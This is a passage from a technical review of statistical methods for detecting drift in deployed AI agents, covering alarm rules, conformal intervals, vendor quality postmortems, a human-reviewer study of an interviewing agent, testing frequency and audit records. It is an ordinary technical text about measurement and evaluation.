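If the drop follows a stable year, detection takes about 17 weeks because the average still includes all the weeks before the drop. GLIDE warns of this inertia and suggests averaging only the most recent batches. A CUSUM avoids the problem because its total returns to zero while the agent is healthy. The CUSUM therefore seems the better choice for a firm that can check a false alarm cheaply, and a confidence sequence the better choice when an alarm would trigger something costly, such as withdrawing a product.

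GLIDE can also estimate each week's failure rate with prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for combining a few human grades with many automatic ones. The weight on the automatic grades must then be chosen using data from earlier weeks, because the guarantee would not hold if the weight were chosen using the current week's data.

### Conformal intervals

A *conformal interval* predicts where the next score will fall, based on how wrong past forecasts were. For an 80% interval, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

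1. Forecast each past score from the scores before it.
2. Record the size of each error.
3. With *n* errors, find the one in position 0.8 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 40 errors, it is the 33rd.
4. Add that error to the next forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

The next score then falls inside at least 80% of the time, whatever the shape of the noise, provided that the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that they could equally well have come in any order. A lasting change in the agent breaks that assumption. *Adaptive* conformal intervals respond by changing the permitted miss rate after each score:

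*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last score fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise. With a target *α* of 20% and a step *γ* of 0.05, each miss lowers the permitted rate by 4 points and widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by 1 point. In the long run about 20% of scores miss, even if the agent changes along the way.

In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026), a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gao, Wang and Yu applied both forms to hourly scores for 50 agents. The 80% intervals contained the later score 80.4% of the time on average, and between 72% and 90% of the time for 90% of the agents. After a release of the coding agent Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and narrowed again over 48 hours. For forecasts three days ahead, conformal intervals covered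 79% of scores and bootstrap intervals covered 74%.

The overall average coverage of 80.4% is hard to reconcile with the results for the two groups of agents. The 15 most volatile agents averaged 64.6% and the other 35 about 80%, which would make the overall average about 75%. Calibrating the volatile agents separately raised their coverage to 80.4% and made the intervals 22% wider.

Ranking 50 agents also involves repeated testing, because there are 1,225 pairs to compare. Gao and colleagues could confidently order 847 pairs when they tested each pair alone. After a correction that limits the expected share of wrong orderings to 20%, 612 remained.

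The study is weak evidence about detecting drift in an agent's abilities. Benchmark results make up only 35% of its score, and the rest comes from adoption, public sentiment and the upkeep of the agent's software. Each forecast also starts from the latest score, so a lasting drop causes one surprise and later forecasts then start from the lower score. The adaptive widening makes a second surprise less likely.

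An 80% conformal interval would also raise false alarms, because an agent's score falls outside it one time in five even without drift. An interval as strict as the three-standard-error limit would need at least 740 past errors, or 14 years of weekly runs. Conformal intervals therefore seem more useful for showing readers how far a published score may move than for raising alarms.

### What would an unchanged agent look like?

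Every alarm rule compares the observed change with a *no-drift reference*, the changes an unchanged agent would show. A mistake in this reference can matter more than the choice of rule.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) demonstrated this with 17 simulated agents in *Recursive Governance*. Their monitor tracks an agent's written reasoning instead of its score. It converts each piece of reasoning into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), averages the vectors separately for 500 approved runs and the latest 100 runs, and measures the distance between the two averages. For agents in the highest risk tier, they compared two ways of setting the alarm threshold. One splits the approved runs into two halves and measures the distance between them. The other, a matched bootstrap, redraws samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs, the same sizes as in the real comparison.

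The noise in the distance depends on the two sample sizes through 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂. This sum is 0.008 for two halves of 250 runs and 0.012 for 500 runs against 100, so a healthy agent's typical distance in the second case is 1.5 times what the split-half method predicts. With the matched reference, the three healthy agents in that tier had distances of 0.70 to 0.83 times the alarm threshold. With the split-half reference, the same agents were above 1.2 times the threshold, and a rule with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% flagged healthy agents about 90% of the time.

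The vectors were synthetic, and the drifting agents were at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so we can learn little from the simulation about detecting slight changes. But the same arithmetic applies to scores, so an evaluator who measures noise by comparing two large baseline runs will set the limit too tight for small weekly runs.

Measuring noise over too short a period has a similar effect. Eight attempts per task on one afternoon don't show how much scores vary from week to week, for instance because the load on the vendor's servers changes. If this weekly variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard error is 1.7 points instead of 1.4. A Shewhart limit based on 1.4 then raises a false alarm about every 137 runs instead of every 741. The best reference is therefore several complete runs of the unchanged agent on different days. Kaplan's null test applied the same principle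 to chat models.

A reference also has to match the question. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four open chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, using 200 fixed questions from each benchmark and three prompt phrasings. The average absolute change in score from one generation to the next was 8.00 points, and 47.5% of the changes were declines.

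To estimate how much scores would move without drift, they pooled the results of all three generations and simulated scores from the pooled success rate. The simulated scores moved by 2.22 points on average, and the observed changes were 3.6 times as large. The simulation treats the three prompt phrasings as independent, which probably makes the estimate too low. Even if all three phrasings always gave identical results, the estimate would rise only to about 3.8 points, less than half the observed change.

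The reference may also be too large, because the models always chose their most probable next token. Rerunning such a model on the same questions should give nearly the same answers, so almost any change in the score on those 200 questions reflects a real difference between generations. The simulated noise matters for claims about other questions of the same kind. Fan and colleagues kept only totals, not the answers to individual questions, so they could not run a paired test. Their audit compares different models sold under one name, some of which differ in size. The audit is good evidence against applying an old score to a new release, but it doesn't measure how much a single deployed model drifts.

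### How well do regression alarms work?

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that raises alerts using two of these tests, a paired bootstrap at the 5% level and a limit of two historical standard deviations. The system can also block the release of an update. A language model grades every step of a run, not only the final result.

The test simulated six kinds of update on each of three agents, for 18 cases in total. Of the system's alarms, 88% were right (its precision), and it caught 94% of the real regressions (its recall). With at most 18 real regressions, a 95% interval for the recall is roughly 70% to 99%.

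A four-month pilot with 18 engineers gave less clear results. The system raised 23 alerts, of which the engineers judged 8 genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. Its precision was between 35% and 87%, depending on how many of the borderline alerts were real. Several may well have been noise, because a 5% test on its own could raise up to 17 false alarms over the pilot's 342 evaluation runs if the agents hadn't changed. Nobody knows how many regressions the system missed, so its recall can't be estimated from the pilot.

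Grading each step helped engineers locate faults. In one case, somebody replaced a structured instruction in a customer-service agent's prompt with a looser one. Guo and colleagues report that the quality of the details the agent supplied when looking up accounts fell significantly, and the team reversed the change within hours.

### Finding the cause

An alarm shows only that the score has moved. The evaluator still has to find out whether the agent (*θ* in the measurement equation) or the instrument (*m*) changed. It makes sense to start with the check that takes the fewest resources.

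**Regrading stored runs** is the grader check described earlier, and it requires no new attempts. Suppose a grader changes its verdict on 32 of 800 stored runs, 28 from pass to fail and 4 from fail to pass. That lowers the score by 3 points. If the grader were merely inconsistent, the changes would go both ways about equally often, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely (*z* = 24/√32 = 4.2).

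**Rerunning a frozen agent** can help show whether the evaluation itself has changed. If an agent that cannot have changed also scores lower than before, the likely cause is the tasks, harness or computer. A model with public weights on the firm's own hardware is best for this, because no vendor can change it. Subtracting the frozen agent's change in score from the current agent's removes any shift in the evaluation that affects both equally.

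The subtraction uses four noisy scores, so its standard error is 1.4 × √4, or 2.8 points. If the current agent fell from 62% to 58% and the frozen one from 55% to 54%, the estimated decline in the agent is 3 points, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. Repeating each of the four runs four times would halve that margin. Running the frozen agent regularly from the start therefore takes much less work than reconstructing its earlier score after an alarm.

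**The firm can restore old versions one part at a time.** This works only if it has *pinned* its versions, meaning it fixed and recorded the exact model, prompt, harness, container and grader. It can then put back the old prompt, rerun the suite, and go on to the next part. Parts can interact, so a change that is harmless alone may do damage when combined with another.

### When vendors degrade their own agents

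Even model vendors, who have better access to their own systems than any customer, have struggled to detect declines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change raised that share to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Two more faults, which began in late August, corrupted the choice of tokens, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

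The early stage would barely have changed an average score. If the fault had affected 0.8% of an agent's attempts and made them all fail, a 60% success rate would have dropped by about half a percentage point, a third of the standard error in the worked example. But the harm was concentrated, because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one misrouted message.

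Anthropic wrote that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. Laboratory tests of the same model could not have revealed a routing fault. The company then developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

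Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a second series of faults, in spring 2026, and adds a cause to the two described earlier. In March, engineers tried to make sessions resume faster by deleting old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. A suite whose tasks all run without a break would never trigger such a bug, however many attempts it included.

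Anthropic tested the instruction to write less internally for several weeks and saw no decline. Engineers found the problem only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the prompt, and says it will release risky changes gradually.

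OpenAI carried out a similar search in October 2025, after complaints about its coding agent Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. The team ran evaluations on every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, on each type of hardware, and on two months of prompt changes. The prompt changes had not caused the problem, but some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. Quality also fell when long sessions forced the model to summarise its own history repeatedly. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

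The search may have missed a regression, which the developer johnzfitch traces in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security change shipped in version 0.43.0 on 1 October 2025. The developer reported it to OpenAI with benchmarks in January 2026. The Codex team had tested a range of versions that included this one, so its evaluations probably didn't exercise what the change slowed or broke. This is one developer's account, but it fits what happened at Anthropic, where the evaluations also didn't cover the faults.

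### Public trackers

Customers who can't inspect a vendor's systems can rerun its agent themselves, and some publish the results. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that runs Claude Code every day on 50 software tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. The tracker uses the ordinary command-line program, so its results would reflect changes to the product as well as to the model.

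The tracker publishes the smallest change it counts as significant: 13.8 points for 50 results, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. Even four weeks of daily runs, which give 1,400 results, would usually miss a lasting drop of 2 points. The tracker treats each result as an independent coin flip. If the tracker repeats the same tasks, this overstates the noise, so its thresholds may be stricter than necessary.

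Short faults are even harder to tell from noise. The instruction that caused the 3% drop was in Claude Code for four days, enough time for the tracker to run 200 tasks. With 200 results, the threshold is about 7 points.

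## How long does an evaluation of a deployed agent stay valid?

Alarm rules help only while a firm keeps testing. Between tests, the firm relies on its last result, which becomes less informative as the agent and its users change. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evaluation evidence decays at different rates in different AI systems and needs renewal once it falls below a threshold, but gives no measured rate. Zhang and Esposito estimated the rate of decay for their job-interviewing agent.

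### Five months of job interviews

The agent interviews people by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, about eleven days apart on average. Their form had checklists in nine families, such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure. The score for a family is the share of its items that the agent passed, and the overall index is the average of the nine family scores. Reviewers also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10 and could flag a critical failure.

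The firm's change log shows three production deploys (releases of a new version to users), on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Daily counts of support tickets are also available from May.

The paper lists no affiliations and has no conflict-of-interest statement. Esposito is chief economist of micro1, a company that sells human evaluation of AI agents. A micro1 event page, *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026), gave him that title the month before the paper appeared. Zhang and Esposito had also written *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) with micro1's chief executive, arguing that demand for human evaluation will persist even as models improve. In *The AI Scaling Bottleneck* (Kaur, 2026), one of micro1's sales directors promotes continuous monitoring for drift. The company therefore benefits if firms conclude that they need frequent human scoring. That is a reason to check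 the study's assumptions closely, although Zhang and Esposito also report results that don't help micro1 sell evaluations, including the lack of proof that evaluation improved the agent.

### Separating the reviewer from the agent

Suppose reviewer A scores a whole spring batch, with an average of 70. In summer, A and a new reviewer, B, each score half of a batch. A's half averages 75 and B's half averages 65. The raw average is 70 both times, so the agent appears unchanged.

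But both halves come from the same weeks. If the recordings were assigned to reviewers at random, the 10-point gap between the halves comes from the reviewers, and on A's scale the agent has improved by 5 points. If B had scored the entire summer batch, the average would have been 65, and nobody could have told whether the agent had got worse or the reviewer was stricter.

In the study, a change in reviewers similarly hid most of the agent's improvement. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch. Reviewer B joined in May, shared nine batches with A, and scored 0.79 SD lower than A. (One SD is the standard deviation of the index across single recordings.) A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in one batch. By 10 August, B was scoring 43% of the recordings, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 SD. The raw average had therefore risen by only 0.13 SD since early May, while the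 agent's adjusted score had risen by 0.48 SD.

Over the whole period, the raw trend was 0.002 SD a month, indistinguishable from zero, while the adjusted trend was 0.102 SD a month (standard error 0.021). A manager who looked only at the raw averages would have concluded that five months of engineering had no effect.

The reviewer's identity also predicted a recording's score far better than its date did. The batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores between recordings, and adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%.

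B's strictness varied by item, however. B scored 1.40 SD below A on latency but only 0.13 SD below on conversation structure. The reviewers disagreed most about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all about events, such as whether the video froze. B was more lenient than A about critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often in the same batches. Each family of items therefore needs its own correction.

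Zhang and Esposito recommend giving a fraction of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer on all batches. They treat a new version of a model grader as a new reviewer, so the same rule applies.

### The two-stage estimate

The first stage is a regression that splits each score into three parts:

score of a recording = batch effect + reviewer effect + noise.

Reviewer A's effect is set to zero by convention, so each batch effect is the average score A would have given if A had scored the whole batch. This stage requires no assumption about how the agent changes between batches.

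The batch effects are still noisy, so the second stage smooths them. It treats the agent's true state as a quantity that moves at random between batches:

state at the next batch = state now + random movement, with variance *q* × weeks elapsed.

The *drift rate* *q* is the variance that unpredicted movement adds to the agent's state per week. If *q* were zero, the smoothed path would be a flat line at the average of all batches, while a very large *q* would make the path pass through every batch effect, including the noise. The researchers chose the value of *q* that made the observed batch effects most probable, so the data determine the amount of smoothing.

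The smoothed index rose by 0.53 SD (standard error 0.07), from 0.05 on 29 March to 0.58 on 10 August. Most of the rise came from a few families of faults. The share of interviews with at least one fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, the only decline that remained statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing nine families. Problems with latency and with the synchronisation of sound and picture also became rarer, while four families showed no change.

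Critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. The deploy of 12 April coincided with rises of 0.20 SD in the index and 4.7 percentage points in critical failures, so a firm that watched only the index would have seen the release as an improvement. But some of these failures may not have been the agent's fault. Engineers later found that when a candidate reconnected, the recording system could overwrite the first part of the interview, and a reviewer might well mark such a recording as a failure.

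### Do the assumptions hold?

The adjustment assumes that B is stricter than A by the same amount in every batch. The measured gap varied between 0.53 and 0.90 SD, which is more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.015). *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) raises the same concern about rating models, which usually assume that a rater's severity is the same for everyone being rated and doesn't depend on the order of rating.

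Variation in the gap matters little for the five-month trend. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, give a somewhat steeper trend of 0.124 SD a month. But the variation can matter a good deal for a single batch. On 1 June the gap was only 0.53 and B scored about half of the recordings, so subtracting the usual 0.79 makes that batch look 0.13 SD better than A's own scores do. The researchers therefore avoid conclusions about single batches. However, their drift rate depends on movement from one batch to the next, so such errors could make the agent seem to drift faster than it does.

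The method also needs a stable rubric. The form did not change and the main reviewers stayed, but if A and B had both gradually become more lenient, the agent would appear to improve, and comparing the two could not reveal the change in leniency. A firm could check for this by having reviewers rescore a few old recordings without knowing their dates, but the study doesn't report such a test.

The weakest assumption is that each batch contained a comparable mix of interviews. The recordings have no information about the job or the candidate, so the researchers looked at the firm's job postings. Software roles grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for April's postings but 44% for August's. Candidates who arrive through advertising may have different equipment or habits from referred candidates, and the researchers cannot tell from the data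 how much this affected the scores.

Still, a changing mix of candidates probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. According to the change log, engineers worked on most of the families that improved, and no logged change addressed the families that stayed flat. Easier candidates would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

### How fast does a result go out of date?

An estimate of how quickly an old result loses value should count only the drift that the firm doesn't already know about. A firm can routinely test after each deploy, so Zhang and Esposito let the agent's state jump freely at the three deploys and estimated the drift rate from the remaining periods. The state typically moved 0.086 SD in a week, with a 95% range of 0.041 to 0.180. Squaring 0.086 gives a drift rate *q* of 0.0074.

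Surprisingly, excluding the deploys barely changed the result. The typical weekly movement was 0.075 SD with them included, so most of the measured movement happened during periods with no new release in the change log.

If the firm stops testing, the variance of its estimate after *h* weeks is

*P* + *qh*,

where *P* is the variance left after the last batch, about 0.003 here. The typical error is the square root of this sum. It reaches 0.18 SD after four weeks, 0.25 after eight and 0.30 after twelve. After about five weeks it equals 0.20 SD, the size of the largest change the researchers saw around a deploy:

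(0.20² − 0.003) / 0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks.

From then on, the firm could not tell whether a change as large as the one from its biggest deploy had happened. After a quarter without testing, its estimate of the critical failure rate would typically be off by 2.9 percentage points. That rate moved by only about four points in the whole study, so the firm would have little idea whether the current rate was near its lowest or its highest.

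The five-week figure is very uncertain because it depends on a variance estimated from only fourteen batches. The 95% range for the drift rate corresponds to 1 to 21 weeks. The estimate also comes from one agent in one period. Drift should be slower for an agent whose vendor serves dated, unchanging versions of its model, and faster for one whose users change rapidly.

Treating drift as steady wandering is also a problem because the index moved in a few steps, around the April deploy, in late May and around the late-July deploys. When the researchers also let the state jump in late May, the estimated drift for the remaining weeks fell to zero, with an upper limit of 0.151 SD for a typical week. The late-May rise, 0.34 SD, was the largest single shift in the index, and nothing in the change log explains it. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the vendor may have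 updated the model without changing its name, or the candidates may have changed.

Suppose unexplained steps of 0.34 SD arrive at random about once in 19 weeks, the time from the first batch to the last complete one. Their variance per week is 0.34²/19, or 0.006, which is close to the estimated drift rate. The chance of at least one step in any five weeks is only about 23%, so a firm's old result would usually still be correct but occasionally be badly wrong. The wandering model instead predicts that the result becomes slightly less accurate every week. The 23% is only an illustration, because one observed step is almost no basis for estimating a rate.

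Steps are a reason to test after particular events as well as on a schedule. *R-BED* (2026), an untested proposal for evaluating whole AI systems, combines the two. Under the proposal, each authorisation to use a system has an expiry date and a list of conditions that end it early. Continuous assurance doesn't require rerunning every test. Conditions alone would probably have missed the late-May step, because no logged event preceded it. An expiry date would have limited how long the firm relied on the old result.

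### How often should a firm test?

Testing more often costs more, and testing less often leaves the firm acting on outdated information. Let *c* be the cost of one batch and *h* the number of weeks between batches, so that testing costs *c*/*h* per week. The variance of the firm's estimate is *P* just after a batch and *P* + *qh* just before the next one, so on average it is *P* + *qh*/2. Let *k* be the weekly loss per unit of variance. The total cost per week is then

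*c*/*h* + *k*(*P* + *qh*/2).

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which is where *c*/*h*² = *kq*/2. Solving for *h* gives

best interval = √(2*c* / (*kq*)).

Zhang and Esposito derive this formula but do not apply it, because they know neither the cost of a batch nor the loss from a wrong estimate. To see how it behaves, suppose a batch costs $1,000 and *k* is $30,000. A firm whose belief about its agent is wrong by 0.2 SD then loses 30,000 × 0.2², or $1,200 a week. With the estimated drift rate,

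√(2 × 1,000 / (30,000 × 0.0074)) = 3.0 weeks.

The best interval would halve to a week and a half if the agent drifted four times as fast, and double to six weeks if a batch cost four times as much. Because the interval depends on the square roots of these inputs, large errors in them have moderate effects. The 95% range for the drift rate gives intervals from 1.4 to 6.3 weeks.

Choosing a somewhat wrong interval also adds fairly little cost. If it tests every three weeks, the firm in the example spends $333 a week on testing and loses another $333 a week because its information goes out of date. Halving or doubling that interval raises the total from $667 to $833 a week, or by 25%. A firm can therefore still use the formula with only a rough idea of its drift rate.

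*k* is the hardest input to estimate. Managers may find it easier to calculate what loss would justify their present schedule and judge whether that loss is plausible. The firm in the study paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or roughly $2,900 per batch. An eleven-day schedule is optimal at that price only if a belief that is wrong by 0.2 SD costs the firm more than $10,000 a week.

The formula assumes that each batch is large enough to replace most of the information in earlier batches, and that uncertainty grows by the same amount every week. Random steps meet the second assumption on average, so the formula also applies to them. But a firm that expects steps could do better by scoring a few recordings every day, tracking the scores on a control chart, and paying for a full batch only after an alarm.

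### What is an evaluation worth if nobody can act on it?

The loss *k* counts only if better information leads the firm to act better. If the firm would treat its agent the same way whatever the score, the evaluation has no effect on the agent's reliability. The evaluation then has a cost but no value, so the best interval in the formula becomes infinite.

"Repair" in this argument can be any response to a result, such as fixing a bug, restoring an old version or cancelling a release, as long as a different score would have led to a different choice.

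Zhang and Esposito illustrate this with two possible faults. Exactly one is real, and each is equally likely to be. The real fault causes a loss of 10, and repairing either one costs 1. An evaluation reveals which fault is real.

| Repairs the team can make | Expected gain without evaluation | Expected gain with evaluation | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
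| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

A team that can make only one repair and has no evaluation picks the right fault half the time, so it expects to gain 5 − 1 = 4. With an evaluation, it always picks the right fault and gains 10 − 1 = 9. A team that can make two repairs makes both if it has no evaluation, so an evaluation only saves it the useless repair. Evaluation is therefore worth most to a team that can fix some faults but not all of them.

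Every batch in the study produced new findings, but production changed only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm found problems faster than it could fix them, although it may instead have chosen to bundle many fixes into a few releases. The rate of critical failures peaked in early May and had been falling for two months by the next production deploy on 16 July, so a logged release can't have started the decline.

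The clearest opportunity for evaluation to prevent harm came before release. Reviewers also scored interviews on the firm's staging system, where engineers try out changes. In June the engineers were working on how the agent handles lost connections. The average impression score on staging fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 at its lowest, and the faulty version never reached production. But the decline began three weeks before the first relevant code change, and no entry in the change log mentions an evaluation result. The evaluation may have stopped a bad release, or the engineers may have noticed the problem themselves.

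The nine checklist scores barely changed during this episode, and the index stayed roughly flat. The reviewer disliked something the checklist didn't cover, and this showed only in the overall impression. That is a good reason to keep one question about overall impression on a technical form.

### Retesting with fewer questions

Testing more often becomes worthwhile when each batch takes fewer resources to run. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied how much of a benchmark a firm can leave out. The agent in the study answers questions about data at Meta, where it has tens of thousands of users a month. One run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours, and an automatic grader marks each answer pass or fail.

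They used the records of 574 full runs over 52 days. The earlier 287 runs served to set up each method, and the later 287 to test it. For each later run they asked how close a method would have come to the full score if it had seen only some of the answers. They compared four methods:

- *Random sampling* runs a random selection of questions.
- *Caching* skips questions that the agent has nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the past week, and fills in the usual result.
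- *A fixed subset* covers the whole range of difficulty. The evaluator sorts the questions by difficulty with the Rasch model, divides them into equal groups, and always runs the middle question of each group.
- *Adaptive testing* chooses each question according to the results so far, favouring those that would reveal most about the current version.

With the last two methods, a fitted model can also predict the agent's results on questions it did not attempt. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The simpler form of adaptive testing describes the agent with one ability, as Rasch's model does, and the other form allows several.

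| Questions run | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Caching did worst. It ran 69% of the questions and still had an average error of 1.54 points, while random sampling would have had an error of less than 1 point. It ranked versions of the agent quite well, but it detects drift poorly. If an update makes the agent fail a question it has always passed, caching still counts that question as a pass.

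Adaptive testing with several abilities was the most accurate, but the company adopted fixed subsets. All the questions in a fixed subset can run at the same time, whereas in an adaptive test each question depends on the previous results. Engineers can also compare two versions question by question, because both are tested on the same questions.

The subset also worked when She and Lin applied it unchanged to 299 runs of five other families of agents. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, against 1.86 for random sampling, though the advantage varied between families. Setting up the subset with fourteen runs from a single day gave an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as with four weeks of data. She and Lin suggest that the agent may have been changing little at the time, so a younger product might need its subset updated more often.

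If the cost of a run is proportional to the number of questions, 200 questions cost 38.5% of a full run. The best testing interval is then multiplied by √0.385, or 0.62. The firm in the earlier example would test every 1.9 weeks instead of every three, if the smaller batch is still precise enough.

It is less clear whether the subsets can detect a small decline. An average error of 1.4 points corresponds to a standard error of about 1.75 points. If the errors in two runs were independent, the difference between the runs would have a standard error of 2.5 points, before adding run-to-run noise. With a fixed subset, some of the error should be the same in both runs and cancel, but the study doesn't measure how much. It also doesn't report how many regressions the subsets would miss or how many false alarms they would cause, which a firm would need to know before using them to approve releases.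 All the data come from one benchmark at one company.

Relying on old results to choose the questions is risky. If an update damages a skill that only a few questions test, and the subset omits those questions, the estimate will hardly change. She and Lin advise refitting the subset after any major change to the agent and periodically running the full benchmark to check the error. This seems essential, since the subset is least trustworthy just after the agent has changed in a new way.

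### Do the users' complaints agree?

An evaluation can be precise and up to date and still measure something users don't notice. Zhang and Esposito therefore compared their scores with support tickets, which don't depend on the reviewers or the recordings. From 5 May to 17 September, candidates filed an average of 46 interview-related tickets a day. As a control, Zhang and Esposito used tickets about other technical issues, which averaged 312 a day. The same people file both kinds through the same system, so a busier month or a change in how people report problems should affect both.

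The number of interview-related tickets grew by an estimated 3.7% a month, which is within the noise. The control grew faster, so interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to it. The estimated number of interviews roughly doubled between May and September, and tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month.

These figures depend on the dates chosen. Between June and August the decline relative to the control was 18% a month. From May to the end of August it was 8% a month and not significant at the 5% level. The direction is the same in every window, which supports the adjusted scores over the flat raw averages, but the size of the decline is uncertain. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of failures, because only some candidates who have a bad interview report it.

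The tickets can't show that the evaluation caused the improvement. The firm evaluated its agent throughout, so there is no comparable period or group without evaluation. Scores and tickets each moved fairly steadily in one direction over the summer, and two steady trends will correlate whether or not they have a common cause. The engineers might have made the same repairs based on their own tests. The largest rise in the index also came in late May, and no logged release explains it.

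The researchers looked for more direct evidence that evaluation results prompted repairs by checking whether the engineers' code changes clustered after reviewers finished a batch. Of the changes, 63% came within seven days of that point, against 67% expected by chance. This is weak evidence against an effect, because in simulations where every change followed a finding, with delays spread over three weeks, clustering was detectable only 37% of the time.

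By September, there were about 428 fewer interview-related tickets a month than there would have been at May's ratio to the control. Reviewers cost $7,806 a month, or about $18 for each ticket in that reduction. If each ticket costs the firm $100 to handle, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of the reduction. At $25 per ticket, it would need to have caused at least 73%. These shares leave out the cost of the engineers' time, and the estimated reduction depends heavily on the baseline month. With June as the baseline, it would be about 1,900 tickets a month instead of 428.

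To measure the effect of evaluation, a firm would have to record which finding led to each repair when it makes the repair, and deliberately vary how intensively it evaluates from one period to the next. Introducing evaluation for one group of users at a time would not work, because a repair to a shared agent reaches all users at once.

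## What makes an evaluation programme auditable?

An evaluation programme is *auditable* if an outsider can recompute a past score, see what has changed in the agent or the test since then, and find out which decision the score led to. The firm in the interview study could not show that its evaluations had led to any repair, because nobody had recorded which finding prompted which change.

### What to record

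An outsider can check a score at two levels. Recomputing it means applying the grader and the analysis to the stored attempts. Rerunning it means having the agent do the tasks again. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a manifest, which lists versions, settings and links to stored files, and a replay bundle, which allows an exact repeat. With a model on a vendor's servers, an exact repeat is usually impossible, so the stored attempts are the most important part of the record. A full record covers:

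- **The agent:** the exact model version, prompts, tools, settings and the service that ran the model.
- **The test:** versions of the harness, containers and tasks, with limits on time and tokens. A *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file, reveals any later edit.
- **The grader:** the version of a program, the model, prompt and settings of an automatic judge, or the identity and rubric of a human rater.
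- **The attempts:** everything the agent wrote and did, with dates, random seeds and errors.
- **The analysis:** the code, the exclusions, and the rules for averaging attempts and computing the interval.

Most published results fall far short of this. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 200,000 results in 31 formats. For 98% of the results, the source did not state which service or software had run the model. Averaged across formats, only 23% of results included the temperature.

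Small undocumented choices can change an evaluation's results. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, audited a study of how consistently eight models extract the structure of a prompt. Some prompts had results from more than one round of testing, and the study did not record the rule it used to choose between them. An equally reasonable rule changed the results of four of the eight models and moved the overall rate of perfect consistency by 7.1 percentage points. The documentation also described a tolerance as relative, while the code treated it as absolute. Results settled early in either 80 or 50 of 98 cases, depending on which definition was used. Sarkar could check this only because the study had saved 293 raw outputs.

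The log can be wrong, particularly if the agent's own harness writes it. For one set of runs, *Hearsay* (2026) published the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls beside its own log, with a script that compares the two byte by byte. Few firms need to make this comparison every quarter, but an auditor could make it for a sample.

### Rules fixed in advance

An evaluator who chooses the rules after seeing the results can make an agent look better without falsifying anything. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 attempts, fails 30 and crashes in 10. Its score is 60% if crashes count as failures and 67% if the evaluator excludes them. Either choice may be defensible, but the evaluator should make it before the run.

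Researchers who use the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) commit in advance to the outcome they will measure, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result. They also name the version and prompt of any model that does the grading, say how they will treat refused or malformed answers, and describe their pilot tests. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is often legitimate, but researchers should tell readers about the ones they didn't use.

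For monitoring, the plan also needs to give each alarm an action, a deadline and a responsible person. For example, after a control chart alarm, an engineer might have one day to regrade the stored runs and three days to rerun the frozen agent. If both checks suggest that the deployed agent caused the alarm, the firm restores the previous version. The plan should also cover inconclusive results. Otherwise someone may keep adding attempts until the score crosses the threshold, which makes false alarms more likely.

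### Changing a test

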